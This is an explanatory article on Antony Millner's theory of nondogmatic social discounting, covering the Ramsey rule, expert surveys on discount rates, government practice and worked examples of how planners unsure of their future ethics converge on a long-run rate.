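# Nondogmatic social discounting: Antony Millner's theory of how planners unsure of their ethics should value the far future

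## Social discount rates and why experts disagree about them

Nondogmatic social discounting is a theory of how a government planner who is unsure of her own ethics should value the far future. The economist Antony Millner published it in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. It concerns the social discount rate, which governments use to compare costs today with benefits decades or centuries later. Economists have argued about this rate for generations, largely because it depends on moral judgements. Millner argues that planners who admit they may change their moral views will still agree on the rate for the distant future.

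The dispute starts from a piece of arithmetic. The present value of a future payoff is the sum today that society would count as equally good. If a payoff B arrives in t years and the discount rate is r, then

present value = B / (1 + r)^t

A payoff's maturity, t, is the number of years until it arrives. The social discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the present social value of a small gain in consumption falls as the gain moves further into the future. At 2%, an extra $1,000 of consumption is worth $980 today if it comes next year and $138 if it comes in a century. The definition refers to a small gain because discount rates suit marginal projects, which are too small to alter the path of the economy.

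### The Ramsey rule

Most economists who discuss r break it into parts with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, in 1928. It begins with an intertemporal welfare function, a rule that ranks whole paths of consumption over time. The usual one adds up the welfare U that people get from consumption c in each year, and shrinks each later year's welfare by a rate ρ:

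W = U(c₀) + U(c₁)/(1 + ρ) + U(c₂)/(1 + ρ)² + …

An extra dollar today raises W by the marginal utility of consumption today. An extra dollar in year t raises it by the marginal utility of consumption in that year, divided by (1 + ρ)^t. The ratio of the two is what the later dollar is worth now, which is what 1/(1 + r)^t measures. Suppose that consumption grows at a steady rate g, and that marginal utility falls in proportion to c^(−η) as people grow richer. Then 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η, and for small rates this is very nearly

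r = ρ + ηg

So a later dollar counts for less on two separate grounds: it comes later, and it goes to people who will probably be richer.

The pure rate of time preference, ρ, discounts welfare only for coming later. If ρ is 1% a year, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for 37% as much as the same welfare today, even if that person is no better off than we are. The growth rate, g, is a forecast of how fast consumption will grow. At 2% a year, consumption doubles in 35 years.

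The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is harder to picture. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, suggest imagining a transfer of one dollar to someone who consumes half as much as the giver, and asking how much of the dollar could be lost on the way before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. If you would accept losing up to 25 cents, η is about 0.4. If you would accept 50 cents, η is 1, and if 75 cents, η is 2. Growth makes future people the richer party. With η = 2 and 2% growth, a dollar for someone 35 years from now is worth 25 cents today, even if ρ is zero. A strong dislike of inequality is therefore a reason to spend less on the future, as long as the future is richer. If consumption were to shrink, it would be a reason to spend more.

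### Rates from markets and rates from ethics

One school takes r from market interest rates. If safe bonds pay 2% above inflation, a public project that returns 1% looks like a waste, since the government could buy bonds instead and leave its successors richer. In an ideal market, the interest rate also equals the rate at which people are willing to trade present for future consumption, because each person borrows or lends until the two rates match.

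The main objection to relying on market rates is that the people most affected by a payoff in 100 years do not trade in today's markets. Parents' concern for their children does not solve this problem. Millner and Heal describe a world in which every generation cares about its children's whole well-being, including the children's concern for their own children. Even in this world, a planner who counts only the living will discount the future as they do, but one who also gives later generations some weight in their own right must discount it less.

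Defenders of market rates can reply that ethics is irrelevant because a planner who wants to help the future should invest wherever the return is highest. Millner and Heal agree that a small project that returns more than the market is worth doing. But a planner could shift as much consumption as she liked through the market only if her trades left prices unchanged, and trades that large would change prices. If her trades must stay small, a project that returns less than the market rate may also be worth doing.

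There are also few market prices from which to infer long-run discount rates. Government bonds typically run for 30 years at most. Millner and Heal cite work by Stefano Giglio and others on homes in Britain and Singapore, where buyers choose between permanent ownership and very long leases. The difference in price implies a discount rate of about 2.6% on payoffs more than a century away, compared with an average return on property of 6%. So even someone who trusts markets completely has little reason to use the same rate for every time horizon.

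The other school starts from the welfare function, picks ρ and η by moral argument, forecasts g and computes r. Critics call this paternalistic, since a planner's morals replace the public's choices, and say that no evidence could settle which values are right. The best-known dispute between the schools was over climate change. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, put the two ends of that dispute at 1.4%, the central rate in Nicholas Stern's review for the British government, and 4.5%, the long-term rate of the American economist William Nordhaus, who argued from market returns. A payment of $1,000,000 due in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $12,000 at Nordhaus's.

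### Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

Within the ethical school, the sharpest disagreement is over whether ρ should be zero. Supporters of zero argue that nobody chooses when to be born, so a fair rule should not favour people for being born earlier. The economist Roy Harrod called a positive ρ "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Supporters of zero sometimes still use a small positive number, such as 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, rather than because they think later welfare matters less. At 0.1%, this reduces the weight on welfare a century from now by only about 10%.

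Of the several arguments against setting ρ = 0, the most intuitively compelling concerns sacrifice. Suppose a policy would deprive the present generation of all its welfare and give a tiny benefit to each of the next T generations. With ρ = 0, the policy counts as an improvement if T is large enough. Kenneth Arrow accepted that impartiality is a basic property of morality, but thought it conflicts here with the principle that each person is an end, and not merely a means to the welfare of others.

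Millner and Heal illustrate the worry with a simple model in which every generation decides how much of its wealth to consume. When η = 1, the best share to leave invested approaches 100% as ρ falls to zero, so each generation consumes almost nothing for the sake of successors who do the same, and no generation enjoys the proceeds. When η = 2 and wealth earns 5% a year, the share approaches 97.6%, which they still find excessively burdensome. The burden is smaller than that figure suggests, because in their equation it is a share of wealth, not income. A generation that consumes 2.4% of its wealth while earning 5% on it saves about half its income, which is a heavy demand but well short of starvation. At η = 4, it saves about a quarter. The objection is strongest against people who combine a zero ρ with a low η.

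Not discounting also creates a technical problem if the future has no end. Total welfare is then infinite on almost any tolerable path, so the totals cannot be used to rank such paths. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no ranking of infinite streams of bounded welfare can meet four conditions at once: it can compare any two streams, it never jumps when welfare changes only slightly, it prefers a stream in which some generation gains and none loses, and it is indifferent when a finite number of generations swap places. The theorem does not apply if humanity will eventually die out, but an undiscounted ranking can then depend heavily on when the planner assumes that will happen, and nobody knows the date.

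A planner who sets ρ at zero again faces the objection of paternalism, because this overrules living people, who seem to discount both for themselves and for their distant descendants. The usual reply is that how people behave does not settle how a government ought to act.

Millner and Heal list Pigou, Solow, Stern and Gollier among the advocates of a zero rate, and Arrow, Samuelson and Nordhaus among those persuaded by the counter-arguments. They find it hard to believe that anyone on either list has made an elementary mistake. That seems right, so it makes little sense to wait for one side to concede.

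### What the experts answered

To measure the disagreement, Drupp and colleagues wrote in 2014 to 627 economists who had each published at least one relevant paper in a leading journal since 2000. They asked what discounting values the economists would advise an international organisation to use for projects with effects beyond 100 years. They analysed 197 replies, of which 185 gave numbers. There were 180 answers on ρ and 173 on η, so at most 173 economists answered both.

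| | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of time preference, ρ | 0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 8% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 0 | 1 | 1.35 | 5 |
| Growth of consumption, g | −2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Recommended social discount rate | 0% | 2% | 2.27% | 10% |

Zero was the most common choice of ρ, but only 38% of respondents put it at 0.1% or below. When asked to divide 100 points between justice to future generations and expected returns on financial assets, 80% gave some to both, with an average of 62 points for justice. Drupp and colleagues estimate that an economist who gave every point to returns would recommend a discount rate two percentage points higher than one who gave every point to justice.

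Millner and Heal used two pairs of values for ρ and η, from opposite extremes of these answers, to show how much the disagreement matters. Suppose consumption grows at 2% a year and a project pays $1,000,000 in 100 years. For an economist with ρ = 0 and η = 0, the discount rate is zero and the payoff is worth $1,000,000 today. For one with ρ = 6% and η = 4, the rate is 6% + 4 × 2% = 14% and the payoff is worth about $2. These valuations differ by a factor of 500,000. Hardly anyone holds such extreme views, but even the valuations of Stern and Nordhaus, both respected economists, differ by a factor of 20.

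The same economists agreed much more on the rate itself. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, later put the same questions to philosophers who had published on discounting. The philosophers' mean recommendation was also 2.27%, and all but one of those who gave a range included 2% in it. Of the 46 philosophers approached, 29 replied and only 11 named a rate, a sample so small that the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between the professions. Many of the philosophers disliked reducing the question to a few parameters.

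Experts can agree on the discount rate but disagree about its components, partly because the components offset each other. Nesje and colleagues took 0.075% for ρ and 1.25 for η as the median philosopher's view, against 0.5% and 1 for the median economist. The philosopher's lower ρ reflects more impartiality between generations and lowers the rate, while the higher η reflects more aversion to inequality and raises it. At growth of 1.7%, the economists' average forecast, the Ramsey rule gives 2.2% for both. When Nesje and colleagues put the two pairs into DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, the recommended emissions paths were almost identical.

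But the match depends on the growth forecast. If growth stopped, the philosopher's rate would fall to 0.075% and the economist's to 0.5%. The philosopher would then value $1,000,000 in a century at about $928,000 today, and the economist would value it at about $607,000.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues found in an earlier draft, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, that only about one in five respondents in either profession recommended exactly the rate that the simple Ramsey rule gives for their own ρ, η and g. For economists, the rule gave 3.48% on average, well above the 2.27% they recommended. Their comments suggest some of the reasons, including uncertainty about growth, which strengthens the case for saving as a precaution, and the growing scarcity of natural goods. Economists, at least, do agree on a rate near 2%, but they reach it through judgements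 that differ from person to person and that nobody has written into a common formula.

### The rates that governments use

Governments have to choose a rate anyway. Britain cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in the autumn of 2026, after a review by two members of the survey team (University of York, 2026). That review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), recommended lower yearly rates for later years, with 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. The United States adopted a default rate of 2% for regulations in 2023, but *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that the White House budget office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which uses constant rates of 3% and 7%. A payoff of $1,000,000 in 100 years is worth about $78,000 today on the schedule recommended for Britain, compared with about $52,000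 at the American rate of 3% and $1,150 at 7%.

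## What a nondogmatic planner is

A nondogmatic planner allows for the chance that her view of ρ and η will change, whereas the Ramsey rule sets a discount rate for every future year as if she will always hold the same view. She now holds one theory, an intertemporal welfare function with its own ρ and η, but gives some probability to holding each of the rival theories later. She counts future welfare as her later selves would judge it, even where she now disagrees with them. A dogmatic planner may also expect to change her mind, but she judges the whole future by the theory she holds now.

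Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, describes nondogmatic planners as "insecure in their current normative judgments". They are insecure only about what they will think later. Jaakkola and Millner (2022), in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, stress that the planner still backs a single theory "unequivocally" at any given moment.

### The equation

Suppose there are several theories worth taking seriously. In the simplest version, a planner who holds theory i ranks paths of consumption by

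V_i(now) = U_i(consumption now) + β_i × Σ_j w_ij V_j(next year)

- V_i(now) is the value of everything from this year on, by her present lights.
- U_i(consumption now) is the welfare people get from this year's consumption, measured with her present utility function, so it depends on her η.
- β_i is the weight she gives to next year's value compared with this year's welfare. It equals 1/(1 + ρ), so a ρ of 1% makes it about 0.99.
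- w_ij is the probability that she will hold theory j next year, given that she holds theory i now. The probability that she keeps her present theory is w_ii.
- V_j(next year) is the value of everything from next year on, as she would judge it if she then held theory j.
- Σ_j is an instruction to multiply each V_j by its probability and add up the results, with her present theory included.

In words, the planner values the future as this year's welfare, as she now measures it, plus a discounted average of the values she may assign next year to everything that follows. Next year she applies an equation of the same form, so she is unsure again every year. Jaakkola and Millner call planners nondogmatic when every w_ij is above zero, which means they never rule out any theory on the list. If w_ii is 1, the equation reduces to the ordinary discounted sum behind the Ramsey rule.

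For example, two theories might share a utility function and differ only in patience, with β at 0.99 for one and 0.95 for the other. Suppose a planner who holds the patient theory has a 10% chance of switching to the other each year. She gives next year's welfare a weight of 0.99, as a dogmatic planner with the same theory would. She gives the following year's welfare a weight of 0.99 × (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 0.976, while the dogmatic planner gives it about 0.980. The proportional gap keeps growing because she has another chance to switch each year.

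The sum makes sense only if all the theories measure welfare on a common scale. If one theory's numbers were a thousand times larger than the others', it would dominate the sum even at a tiny probability. Millner and Heal admit that assuming a common scale is "not innocuous" in a related method. In Millner's theory, the scale affects how a planner values the near and middle future, but not the discount rate on which all planners eventually converge.

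In the general version, the planner gives direct weight to her selves in every later year:

V_i(now) = U_i(consumption now) + Σ_s β_i,s × Σ_j w_ij,s V_j(s years from now)

Planner i puts weight β_i,s on value as she will judge it s years from now, and w_ij,s is the probability that she will hold theory j by then. Each planner's weights β_i,s must add up to less than 1, which keeps total value finite.

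Her probabilities must also be consistent over time. Her chance of holding theory j in ten years must equal the sum of her chances of getting there through each theory she might hold in year four. Millner proves in the online appendix to *Non-dogmatic Social Discounting* that her beliefs meet this condition only if they come from a Markov chain, a single table of yearly switching probabilities applied repeatedly. With two theories and a 2.5% chance of switching either way each year, the chance that she holds the other theory in two years must be 4.875%.

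A Markov chain has no memory, so a planner who has held a theory for 40 years is as likely to drop it as one who adopted it last year. And because no w_ij is zero, she never expects to settle on a theory, which is an odd belief for someone who thinks that reflection makes progress.

### Should she care what she will think later?

Millner's argument starts from the disagreement about ρ and η. He and Heal think economics can still offer something useful on the far future. They adopt the economist Amartya Sen's view that several incompatible ethical theories can survive hard, impartial scrutiny. If so, a planner should be humble enough to admit that she may one day hold a different theory, and should therefore give weight to what she would then value.

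The starting point seems safe, because someone who believes ρ has one right value can accept it, as long as she isn't certain she has found it.

The inference from disagreement to a future change of mind is weaker. Disagreement is evidence that the planner may be wrong, but not that she will find out. A stubborn planner could think her theory is 40% likely to be mistaken and still be almost certain that she will never give it up. If the w_ij are forecasts, hers should be close to zero, which makes her nearly dogmatic despite her doubts. If they measure humility instead, something other than a forecast has to determine their size. Jaakkola and Millner consider one change every 40 years a reasonable and arguably conservative baseline, but they chose it by judgement, not from data on how often planners change their minds.

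I expect most critics to attack the final step, from "I may think differently" to "I should give weight to what I would then think", and two imaginary planners show why.

Anna and Beth both set ρ at zero today, and both see a one in ten chance that they will favour 3% in ten years' time. Anna thinks that if she changes, it will be because she has reconsidered Arrow's argument about sacrifice and found that she can't answer it. Beth thinks it will be because the finance ministry has worn her down. It asks every year why her projects look so good, and a ρ of 3% would end the argument. Anna has a reason to give her later view some weight now, much as she would defer to a colleague who had thought about the problem for longer. Beth doesn't, and might sensibly try to write a zero rate into law while she still believes in it. The equation still treats them the same way, because their switching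 probabilities are equal.

Real offices can change in the same way as Beth. In 2024, an official in the White House budget office might have foreseen that a new president would drop the 2% default discount rate. That would have been a reason to expect a return to 3% and 7%, but not a reason to think better of those rates.

The best reply is to restrict w_ij to changes the planner would accept as improvements, such as those from argument or experience, and to leave the rest of the probability on her present theory. Anna's later view then keeps its weight, while Beth's loses it. A defender can add that present views have causes too. Beth may have picked up her zero rate from a persuasive teacher, and if she can't tell persuasion from pressure, she has less reason to favour her present view.

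But this reply requires the planner to decide now which changes would be improvements, and a determined partisan can exclude every change that leads away from her own theory. Harrod came close to this when he called a positive ρ the conquest of reason by passion. The reply therefore works least well against the most committed people, whose disagreement is the hardest to settle. It also means that the w_ij are no longer forecasts of who will be in charge. Beth would plan as if her worn-down self would never take over, and that self could then undo the plan.

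Another difficulty is that nobody has future selves 150 years from now. Over such periods, the "selves" must be either successors in the same office or the future selves of an idealised planner who stays in office indefinitely. Doubt about one's own judgement is a weaker reason to defer to a successor than to a future self, because the successor may never have shared one's outlook.

### Earlier readings of the same equations

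The mathematics predates the idea of nondogmatism. It comes from models of altruism between generations by Debraj Ray, by Maria Saez-Marti and Jörgen Weibull, and by Simone Galperti and Bruno Strulovici. In these models, people care about their descendants' well-being as the descendants see it, including their concern for those who come after them. V_j is then somebody else's well-being, so the models don't require anyone to change her mind. Millner (2016) let people differ in their preferences, including how altruistic they are, and found that they would still agree on how to discount utility in the long run.

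In *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, an earlier draft of the published article, Millner took V_j to be another expert's opinion. Each expert may hold any view on ρ and η, but may not impose it on later experts who disagree, so she gives their judgements some weight in her own. Millner meant this to answer the charge of paternalism. Nordhaus had accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire" by choosing ethical parameters for the whole world.

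The published version has some advantages over the draft. It does not require a planner to accept anyone else's authority. It also explains why the weights apply only to the future, which is where all of a planner's later selves are. If a planner listens to other experts out of respect for them, it is hard to see why next year's experts should count and today's should not. An appendix to the draft shows that the equations could include today's experts, but Millner left them out of the main model because he found their weights hard to interpret and calibrate.

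But the published version no longer answers the charge of paternalism, because a planner who defers only to her own later selves may still overrule everyone else. It also lacks the draft's natural source for the weights, since surveys can measure how many experts hold each view but not how likely one planner is to change hers. And the draft works better over long horizons, because there will probably still be experts in 150 years.

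### Other ways to handle rival theories

Philosophers writing about moral uncertainty usually imagine someone who divides her belief among several theories today and acts on the weighted average. With 90% belief in the patient theory above and 10% in the impatient one, she would give next year's welfare a weight of 0.986. The nondogmatic planner gives it 0.99 because she has no doubts yet. She averages again every year, whereas the morally uncertain planner averages only once, at the start. The stubborn planner who suspects she is wrong but will never change is morally uncertain but not nondogmatic.

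Averaging experts' views also happens only once. Martin Weitzman did this in 2001 with a survey of economists whose mean answer was just under 4%, and Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser later studied the averaging of people's time preferences. Heal and Millner proposed averaging in 2014 as a compromise on climate policy, and showed that the combined rate falls over time towards the lowest in the group. Suppose one expert discounts payoffs at 1% and another at 5%, and a committee gives their present values equal weight. The committee's rate is 2.79% for a payoff in 10 years, 1.68% for one in 100 years and 1.23% for one in 300. The expert with the higher rate values distant payoffs at almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the other. By contrast, a nondogmatic planner's long-run ρ is generally a mixture of all the theories' values. Averaging also requires someone to set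 the weights, and everyone else must accept that person's authority.

In *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024) object that averaging is not cautious enough for important decisions. Their planner values a policy at every discount rate, adds a penalty to the results from rates she finds implausible, and judges the policy by the lowest total.

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, argue against settling on a single rate in advance. They combined seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, with six climate models, and found the cheapest emissions policy for each of the 42 combinations. A policy's regret under a given combination is the extra cost of following it instead of the best policy for that combination. Their rule picks the policy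 whose largest regret is smallest, and it pointed to a rate of 2%. The planner needs no probabilities, so she does not have to guess how often she will change her mind. But the result can depend heavily on which extreme rates are included. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026), which restates the approach, acknowledges that measuring social welfare by discounted world output is another limitation of this work. Doing so reduces disputes about ρ and η to a dispute about a single discount rate.

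### Keeping to a plan

A planner is time consistent if she will later want to carry out the plans she makes now. The averaging committee is not time consistent. Suppose that in year 100 it could make an investment that returns 2% after one year. Today it discounts year 101 relative to year 100 at about 1.1%, so it plans to invest. But in year 100, a committee with the same two views and equal weights will discount the coming year at nearly 3%, so it will refuse.

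In the one-year version of the equation, a planner whose theory keeps changing cares about later years only through the judgement of next year's self. For each theory she might hold by then, she wants whatever that self will want. Her plan can therefore specify different actions for different theories, and she has no wish to restrict her future self's choices.

Her present and future selves will disagree if she also gives direct weight to selves further ahead, even if her theory never changes. For example, she might put a weight of 0.8 on value as judged next year and 0.1 on value as judged the year after. Welfare next year then counts for 0.8. Welfare in two years counts for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1, or 0.74, because it contributes to value as judged in both years. Today she would give up one unit of welfare next year for 1.08 units the year after. When next year comes, she will demand 1.25 units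 for the same trade. Jaakkola and Millner prove that nondogmatic preferences are time consistent only if the planner gives direct weight to next year's self alone.

How much this matters depends on who the later judges are. Millner and Heal think it is too demanding to expect groups of people separated by decades or centuries to share one plan. But if the judges are one person's later selves, as in the published theory, a plan she already knows she will abandon is harder to defend, and the one-year version models her better.

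## Why nondogmatic planners agree about the far future

Nondogmatic planners agree about the far future because each values it only through her later selves. In the one-year version of the equation, a planner cares about a payoff 300 years away because next year's self will care about it. That self will care because the following year's self will, and so on for 300 steps. The rival theories mix a little more at each step, until the theory she started from no longer affects the long-run rate.

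### Two planners

Suppose there are only two theories. The patient planner has β = 0.99 and η = 2, and the impatient planner has β = 0.96 and η = 1. Each has a 97.5% chance of keeping her theory from one year to the next, and consumption grows at 2% a year. If they were dogmatic, the patient planner would discount at 1.0% + 2 × 2% = 5.0% and the impatient planner at 4.1% + 1 × 2% = 6.1%. (Rates in this section compound continuously, so ρ is −ln β.)

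With P for patient and I for impatient, their equations are

V_P(now) = U_P(now) + 0.99 × [0.975 V_P(next year) + 0.025 V_I(next year)]

V_I(now) = U_I(now) + 0.96 × [0.025 V_P(next year) + 0.975 V_I(next year)]

Multiplying out the brackets leaves four weights:

| | Weight on V_P next year | Weight on V_I next year |
|---|---|---|
| Patient planner | 0.96525 | 0.02475 |
| Impatient planner | 0.024 | 0.936 |

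Call this grid of numbers, or matrix, F. If V and U each stand for a pair of numbers, one per theory, a single line covers both planners: V(now) = U(now) + F × V(next year). The same line will hold next year, so V(next year) equals U(next year) + F × V(in 2 years). Repeating the substitution gives

V(now) = U(now) + F × U(in 1 year) + F² × U(in 2 years) + F³ × U(in 3 years) + …

The weights on welfare s years ahead are therefore the entries of F raised to the power s. Each entry adds up the contributions of every route by which a planner could move from one theory to another in s years. A route contributes more if it is more probable and if she holds the patient theory for more of those years.

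The Perron–Frobenius theorem describes what happens when s is large. If all the entries of a matrix are positive, its largest eigenvalue is a positive number μ, and after enough multiplications, each further one scales every entry by μ. The starting theory still affects how large a planner's weights are, but not how fast they shrink.

For a two-by-two matrix, μ is the larger solution of a quadratic equation. Here the equation is μ² − 1.90125μ + 0.90288 = 0, so μ = 0.979. Both planners therefore end up with the same pure rate of time preference, ρ̂ = −ln μ, or about 2.1%, which is between their own rates of 1.0% and 4.1%.

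The result depends on how firmly the planners hold their views. If each kept her theory with probability 0.5, ρ̂ would be 2.5%, and at 0.999 it would be 1.1%. Holding views more firmly lowers the rate because it makes long unbroken spells of patience more likely. Over centuries, those spells account for nearly all the weight on future welfare, because a long impatient spell discounts the welfare at its end to almost nothing.

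### Which η counts

The planners must also agree on how much an extra dollar is worth to the richer people of the future. At 2% growth, consumption after 300 years is about 400 times today's level. An extra dollar then adds 1/400 as much welfare as it does now if η = 1, and 1/160,000 as much if η = 2. Both planners give some weight to both valuations, and the larger one soon dominates, so the lowest η on the list determines the long-run rate in a growing economy. The consensus long-run rate is 2.1% + 1 × 2% = 4.1%.

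In a shrinking economy, the consensus discount rate uses the highest η, because marginal utility rises fastest under the theory most averse to inequality. If consumption fell by 1% a year, the rate would be 2.1% − 2 × 1%, or about 0.1%.

Planners who agree on the discount rate can still disagree about present value. The table compares the two planners at increasing maturities, assuming that an extra dollar today brings the same gain in welfare under both theories.

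| Maturity | Patient planner's rate | Impatient planner's rate | Ratio of their present values | Ratio if both were dogmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.9% | 6.2% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 years | 4.8% | 5.8% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 years | 4.7% | 5.3% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 200 years | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| Limit | 4.1% | 4.1% | 1.8 | grows without bound |

No matter how distant the payoff is, the patient planner values it at about 1.8 times the impatient planner's figure. Nondogmatism stops this ratio from growing but doesn't bring it down to one. The rates in the table overstate the planners' disagreement about the far future because each is an average over the whole period, including the early years, when they disagree more. In year 100, they discount the coming year at 4.49% and 4.53%.

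### A consensus below everyone's own rate

The planners' consensus rate is 4.1%, lower than the 5.0% and 6.1% they would use if they were dogmatic. For example, once they allow for changing their minds, both accept a small project that returns 4.5% a year and pays out in 400 years, which either would reject if she were dogmatic.

This happens because the consensus takes its η from the impatient planner and most of its patience from the patient one. On the dominant routes, a planner is patient for most of the 400 years and holds the theory with η = 1 when the money arrives. She barely discounts during the wait, and the recipients' wealth doesn't much reduce the value she places on the money.

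Whether this is a flaw depends on how people choose ρ and η. Someone who treats them as answers to separate questions can reasonably change her mind about one and then the other. But many people choose them together. A planner with a low ρ may accept η = 2 because a lower η would require enormous savings from the present generation. Combining her ρ with somebody else's η ignores her reason for choosing the pair. This matters less because discount rates apply only to marginal projects, which cannot impoverish a generation, but she would still be endorsing a rate that neither theory supports.

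The role of the lowest η is harder to defend. In the limit, the theory with the lowest η counts however improbable it is, so adding one eccentric theory can change the consensus. Millner uses 0.05 as the smallest η in an illustration, which would reduce the growth term to 0.1% at 2% growth. The effect would take a long time to appear. If one theory in 173 had η = 0.05, all the others had η = 1 and each was equally likely, it would take about 270 years for that one theory to matter as much as the rest combined.

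### The general theorem

Millner's Proposition 1 proves the same result for any number of theories. The discount rates of all nondogmatic planners converge on ρ̂ + η̂g as maturity grows, where g is the long-run growth rate of consumption. The planners may disagree about utility functions, how much weight to give the future and how likely they are to switch. If a theory's η varies with income, the result depends on the value η approaches as people become extremely rich or, in a shrinking economy, extremely poor. The weights on future value must still add up to less than 1. In the general equation, F is a much larger matrix, but its largest eigenvalue plays the same role.

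Millner's proof requires only that each planner gives some weight to her own theory in every later year, and that the possible switches form a loop through all the theories. A planner can therefore dismiss some rival theories. For example, someone with Stern's views might find it unthinkable to adopt Nordhaus's, as long as she might move to a position in between, people there might move on to Nordhaus's, and his followers might adopt Stern's.

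The loop breaks if a planner never leaves her theory. If the impatient planner in the example were dogmatic, she would stay at 6.1% while the patient planner converged on 5.5%. If the patient planner were the dogmatic one, the impatient planner would converge on the patient planner's 5.0%, so a dogmatist can sometimes bring the other planner to her own rate by refusing to doubt her theory.

By Proposition 2, ρ̂ falls whenever any planner gives more weight to any future self. As the weight that planners give to rival theories shrinks towards zero, ρ̂ falls to the rate of the most patient theory. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, summarise this as what happens when people see a small probability that their discount rate is incorrect, though strictly speaking the model requires a small probability that they will change it.

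Even slight doubt is enough to make the planners agree about the far future, though with no doubt at all they would disagree permanently. Slight doubt can have such a large effect because the effect has a long time to build up. With a switching rate of 0.1% a year, the weights the impatient planner puts on welfare over roughly the next 110 years still mainly reflect her own impatience.

Wider disagreement can also lower ρ̂. Millner proves this for a special case in which planners differ only in one impatience parameter and treat rival theories symmetrically. In the example, the planners' own values of ρ average about 2.5%. If both held that value, the consensus would also be 2.5%, but because they differ, it is 2.1%.

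So far growth has been certain. If it varies independently from year to year, with mean μ and variance σ², the consensus for theories with constant η becomes

ρ̂ + the lowest value, among the theories, of (μη − ½η²σ²)

Here μ is mean growth, not the eigenvalue. The subtracted term reflects precaution, because extra consumption is worth most if growth turns out badly, especially when η is high. With mean growth of 2% and a standard deviation of 4%, the consensus rate in the example falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 10%, a theory with η = 5 would bring the growth term down to −2.5%, so the lowest η would no longer determine the consensus. In a 2017 draft, Millner noted that the growth term stays positive for every theory with η below 2μ/σ², a condition that the usual estimates satisfy.

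All of this assumes that consumption follows the same path whichever theory the planner comes to hold, as it does when she is judging a marginal project. Jaakkola and Millner consider planners whose choices steer the whole economy, and replace the eigenvalue with a long-run average of ρ, which would be about 2.5% in the example. This change is puzzling because their theorem allows consumption to be the same under every theory, and in that case the two formulas conflict. Present value is still an average over possible routes, so the patient routes should still count for more than their share, which supports using the eigenvalue.

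### Theories that measure welfare in different units

The equation needs a common scale of welfare, but the limit is the same whichever scale the planners use. If we multiply one theory's utility by ten and keep the weights fixed, F does not change, so μ does not change either. The present values change by at most a constant factor, and the effect of a constant factor on a yearly rate shrinks to zero as the number of years grows.

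The units of utility matter a great deal for nearer payoffs. If the impatient theory's utility were ten times as large as the table above assumes, the patient planner's discount rate for a payoff in 50 years would drop from 4.8% to 1.1%, and the impatient planner's would rise from 5.8% to 6.6%. Nondogmatism would then have widened their disagreement fivefold.

In his appendix, Millner sets today's consumption at 1 "without loss of generality". The choice doesn't affect the limit, but when theories differ in η, changing today's consumption from 1 to 10 changes the theories' scales relative to one another. In the example, this has exactly the effect just described. Setting today's consumption at 1 assumes that every theory places the same value on an extra dollar today. This is a natural convention for a method that expresses everything in today's dollars, but it is also an ethical assumption,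 and any estimate of how quickly planners converge depends on it.

### How soon they agree

A theorem about the limit is of little use to a government planning for the next 50 years. To find out how much planners would agree by then, Millner modelled 173 of them, each with a theory based on one of the 173 survey responses on ρ and η. Every year, each planner keeps her theory with a fixed probability and otherwise moves to one of the other 172 with equal probability. He compared probabilities of keeping the theory of 97.5%, 95%, 90% and 80%, with growth at 2%, and measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the planners' discount rates.

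The gap narrows as maturity grows, and it narrows faster when planners switch theories more often. At a switching rate of 2.5%, a planner has a 28% chance of keeping today's theory without a break for 50 years. That chance falls to 8% at a rate of 5%, 0.5% at 10% and about one in 70,000 at 20%.

In Millner's 2018 draft, the gap shrinks by more than a factor of eight beyond 50 years when planners give 90% of the weight to their own theory. That figure appears only in the draft, which keeps the weight at 90% at every future date instead of letting it fall as switches accumulate. According to the published appendix, this difference hardly affects the results, so the eightfold figure is probably a fair guide.

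Most of the early convergence comes from the growth term. By year 50, at 2% growth, an extra dollar is worth 95% of its present value under a theory with η = 0.05 but only 13% under one with η = 2. Theories with a high η therefore soon add little to any planner's sum. Pure time preference (ρ) converges more slowly because it depends on planners changing their minds. Millner finds that disagreement about the growth term is larger at the start, but that beyond 50 years almost all of the remaining variation comes from ρ.

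The two-planner example follows the same pattern. Over the first 50 years, the difference between the planners' growth terms falls from 2 percentage points to 0.1, while the difference in pure time preference falls only from 3.1 to 1.1. Their total rates hardly converge in that time, because the two differences partly cancel out at the start.

Planners who disagree mainly about η converge much faster. According to the 2018 draft, the middle 90% of survey answers ran from 0 to 3.85% for ρ and from 0.2 to 3 for η. A dogmatic planner near the bottom of both ranges, with ρ = 0.1% and η = 0.2, would discount at 0.5%, while one at the top of both would discount at 9.9%. If the same two planners were nondogmatic, with a switching rate of 2.5%, their rates for a payoff in 50 years would be 2.1% and 3.6%.

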